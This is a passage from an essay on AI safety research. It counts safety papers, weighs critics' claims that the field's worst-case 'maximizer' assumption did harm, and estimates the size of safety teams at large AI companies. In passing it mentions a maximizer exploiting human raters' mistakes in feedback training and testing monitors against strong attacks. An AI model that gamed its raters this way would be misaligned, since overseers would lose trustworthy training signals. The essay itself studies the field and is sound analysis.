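Most of the growth in safety research has also come from researchers outside the community in which the maximizer convention developed. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* counted nine safety papers at the machine learning venues it tracks in 2019, five of which had a known safety organization or funder behind them. In 2026 it counted 954, of which only 150 had such backing. The count leaves out workshop papers, reports and blog posts, where a large part of safety work appears, so it probably understates how much people still write about maximizers.

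The critics have a better case about the early years, when the field was tiny and mostly theoretical. But it isn't obvious what else researchers should have done then, since they had no general-purpose AI agents to experiment on. They might have learned more about neural networks, which some of them dismissed. To show that the standard did harm, a critic would need examples of promising safeguards that researchers dropped because a maximizer could defeat them. Training on human feedback is not an example, because companies adopted it even though a maximizer could exploit the raters' mistakes.

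None of these counts measures the assumptions behind the research. An engineer who has never read about expected utility may still test a monitor against the cleverest attack she can devise. A theorist may also study maximizers without recommending that anyone design for them. A better survey would record what each paper assumes about its AI's goals and abilities, and whether it rejects any alternatives for failing in the worst case.

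The number of people working on safety may matter more than how they divide their time. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) put the safety team at less than 5% of staff at each of the five large AI companies it listed, and less than 1% at one of them. At a company with 2,000 employees, 5% would be 100 people. If ten of them worked on maximizers, moving all ten to other safety problems would increase the effort there by about 11%, from 90 people to 100. Raising the safety team's share to 6% of staff would add 20 people.
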